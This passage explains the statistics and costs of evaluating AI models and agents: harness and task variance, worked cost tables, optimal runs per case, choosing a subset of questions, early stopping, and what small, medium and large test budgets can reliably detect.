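Adding cases can't correct for a test that uses only one harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed about 30,000 agent runs to find out how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between models. They call that share reliability. In their formula, a test with unlimited tasks still has a reliability of only

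M / (M + H/h)

Here M is the variance between models, H is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better than others, and h is the number of harnesses. If M and H are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8. On the benchmarks studied, most of which used two or three harnesses, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10.

This limit matters for leaderboards that claim to rank models in general. A developer usually wants to know how a model will do in one harness, and Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of fixed model and harness pairs were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. But if the developer later rebuilds the harness, the old ranking may no longer hold.

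Varying the tasks helps in a similar way. For ranking models on agent work in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. A company that wants one model for several departments should include test cases from each department.

### The cost formula

The cost of a test is

cases × runs × models × cost per run + writing and labelling + grading + engineering + upkeep

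The table below works this out for two tests that compare two models, one using short questions with fixed answers and the other using long coding tasks. A short answer costs about as much to generate as a judge's verdict, which Lukassen and colleagues priced at less than a cent in 2026, so the table uses one cent. For coding, it uses $6.72, the average cost Franzen reports for Claude Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode at High effort. The hours and wages are assumptions.

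| Item | Short answers | Long coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cases × runs × models | 600 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 runs | 100 × 3 × 2 = 600 runs |
| Model runs | $60 | $4,032 |
| Writing and labelling | 5 minutes each at $40 an hour: $2,000 | 2 hours each at $100 an hour: $20,000 |
| Grading | By program: $0 | By program, plus 25 hours of reading results: $2,500 |
| Engineering | 16 hours at $100: $1,600 | 80 hours at $100: $8,000 |
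| Upkeep (replacing a quarter of the cases) | $500 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$4,160** | **$39,532** |

In both tests, people cost far more than the models do. Trying one more model later would cost $30 in the first test and about $2,000 in the second, plus the cost of any reading of results. Higher reasoning effort can raise the models' share of the cost, though. At Max effort, where Fable cost $44.70 per task, the coding runs would cost $26,820 and the whole test about $62,000.

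These prices also help to decide how many times to run each case. If writing a case costs W and running all the models on it once costs R, the most precise result for a given budget comes from about

K = √( (W / R) × (S / V) )

runs per case. For a comparison of two models, V is the variance of the difference between their pass probabilities and S is the run-to-run noise of both models together. If S and V are equal, a coding task that costs $200 to write and $13.44 to run on both models deserves about four runs. At Max effort it deserves one or two. For short questions the formula gives 13 runs, although most of the benefit comes from the first few.

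### Published costs

The best-documented total is for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tested agents on nine benchmarks. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), the leaderboard cost about $40,000 in 2025, even though it ran each combination of model and harness only once. A median run cost $22 on a benchmark of 50 airline customer-service tasks and $163 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Individual SWE-bench tasks cost from $0.08 to $32, depending mainly on the model and harness.

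Harder tasks and longer reasoning have kept costs high in 2026. Based on Franzen's averages, running Fable 5.2 three times on each of FrontierCode's 132 tasks would cost about $2,700 at High effort and $17,700 at Max.

Benchmark makers seldom publish what they pay experts. CUAD is a set of 510 contracts that law students labelled and experienced attorneys reviewed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova cite an estimate that it cost about $2 million to make, or roughly $3,900 per contract, though each contract needed many labels.

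A budget should also allow for cases that turn out to be unusable. Kelly and colleagues wrote 1,575 questions in complete families and kept 544, after dropping those that people found too hard, those with unclear wording or wrong answers, and some redundant variants. If a lawyer charges $300 to write a case and a third of the cases pass review, each usable case costs $900.

### Smaller test sets

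When each run is expensive, a team can save money by running only the most informative cases. Tasks that every model passes or every model fails can't separate good models from bad ones. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. The remaining tasks predicted full scores much less accurately than rankings, especially for agents with an unfamiliar harness.

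A company that needs to know how often the model will fail should therefore keep the full test. The filter also needs results from several earlier models, which a new private test doesn't have. Those models shouldn't include the candidates, or the filter may favour one of them.

Other methods try to predict the full score from a few questions. In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (May 2026) showed that this is an ordinary statistical problem with two steps. The first is to choose the questions. Their method starts with the question whose results are most informative about models' total scores, then adds others that are informative but overlap little with those already chosen. The second is to fit a regression that predicts a model's full score from its results on those questions. The regression also includes pairs of questions,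 because passing both may be more informative than the two passes counted separately.

With results from 30 earlier models and 10% of the questions, this method had a typical error of 1.9 points, compared with 3.5 points for the average score on a random 10%. It was nearly as accurate on model families that weren't in its data.

But the method was less accurate than a random subset of questions on models stronger than those used to fit it. When Bowyer and colleagues chose the questions and fitted the regression using models from the weaker half, then tested it on the top 30%, its error rose to 11.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the random subset. It also put about 24% of pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the random subset. A buyer looking at a new release often has the same problem, because most past results come from weaker models.

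A correction based on a random subset worked slightly better than the plain average, with an error of 3.6 points. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's result on every question, then compares those predictions with the new model's results on the subset and adjusts for the average difference. Poor predictions do little harm, because the subset is still a random sample.

A team with many separate tests can also skip some of them. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) found that scores on MMLU's 57 subjects are so closely related that two underlying factors explain 90% of the variation among 5,452 models. One good way to choose tests is to make sure that the scores on each skipped test are closely related to those on a chosen one. For example, one of three near-identical chemistry tests can stand in for the other two, while a test that resembles no other predicts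 only its own scores. The selections still worked fairly well for models released later.

Some models are still hard to predict. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), the prediction error varied about 40-fold across 84 models. Predicted scores are safer for deciding which tests to run next than for choosing a model. The company should run any test that covers something it must get right, such as refunds, even if other tests predict the result well.

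### Stopping early and screening

A team can also stop a test early once the result is clear, but it has to plan the checks in advance. If it checks for significance five times during the test and stops at the first p-value below 5%, two equal models will appear different about 14% of the time. With one check halfway and one at the end, a threshold of 2.9% at each keeps that rate at 5%. The full test then needs about 640 cases instead of 580 to detect a four-point lead. When the lead is that large, though, the test will stop halfway nearly half the time, so it will use about 500 cases on average.

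Stopping early saves the most when runs are expensive. It saves little on a short-answer test if staff have already written all the cases.

Screening reduces the number of runs when there are many candidates. A company with eight models would need 4,640 runs to test them all on 580 cases. If it first tries each on 100 development cases and sends only the best three to the final test, it needs 2,540. However, a model that is four points better than seven equally good rivals will miss the top three about one time in eight. The company can reduce that risk by also keeping any model that scores close to third place.

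### What a small, medium or large budget buys

The retailer's support requests are cheaper to turn into cases than coding tasks are. If each case takes $20 of staff time, and everything else costs $2,000 for 50 cases, $11,000 for 200 and $20,000 for 1,000, the totals are about $3,000, $15,000 and $40,000.

| Cases | Chance that a model 4 points better comes out ahead | Lead the test can detect with 80% power | Highest plausible rate of a mistake that never appeared |
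|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79% | About 20 points | 7% |
| 200 | 95% | 6.7 points | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 3.1 points | 0.4% |

The second column counts a tie as half a win. The figures assume independent cases and 12% disagreement, or 30% for the 20-point lead, because models that far apart must disagree more often.

With $3,000, the retailer can reject a model that can't use the retailer's tools or misreads its returns policy. But it can't reliably choose between two good models, so it should pick the cheaper one unless the other scores much higher.

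A 200-case test costs $15,000 and can detect a lead of about seven points, which is enough to check whether a much cheaper model is seriously worse. It can't establish that two models are equally good, because even if they tie, either could still be almost five points better. Results for a single type of request, with perhaps 50 cases, are as uncertain as those of the small test.

A $40,000 test can detect a three-point lead and give useful results for several types of request. It can also show that a serious mistake is rare, but can't rule it out. If the retailer handles 100,000 requests a year, a rate of 0.4% would mean 400 such mistakes. Detecting a one-point lead would take about 9,400 cases, and both models would probably be out of date by the time staff had written them.
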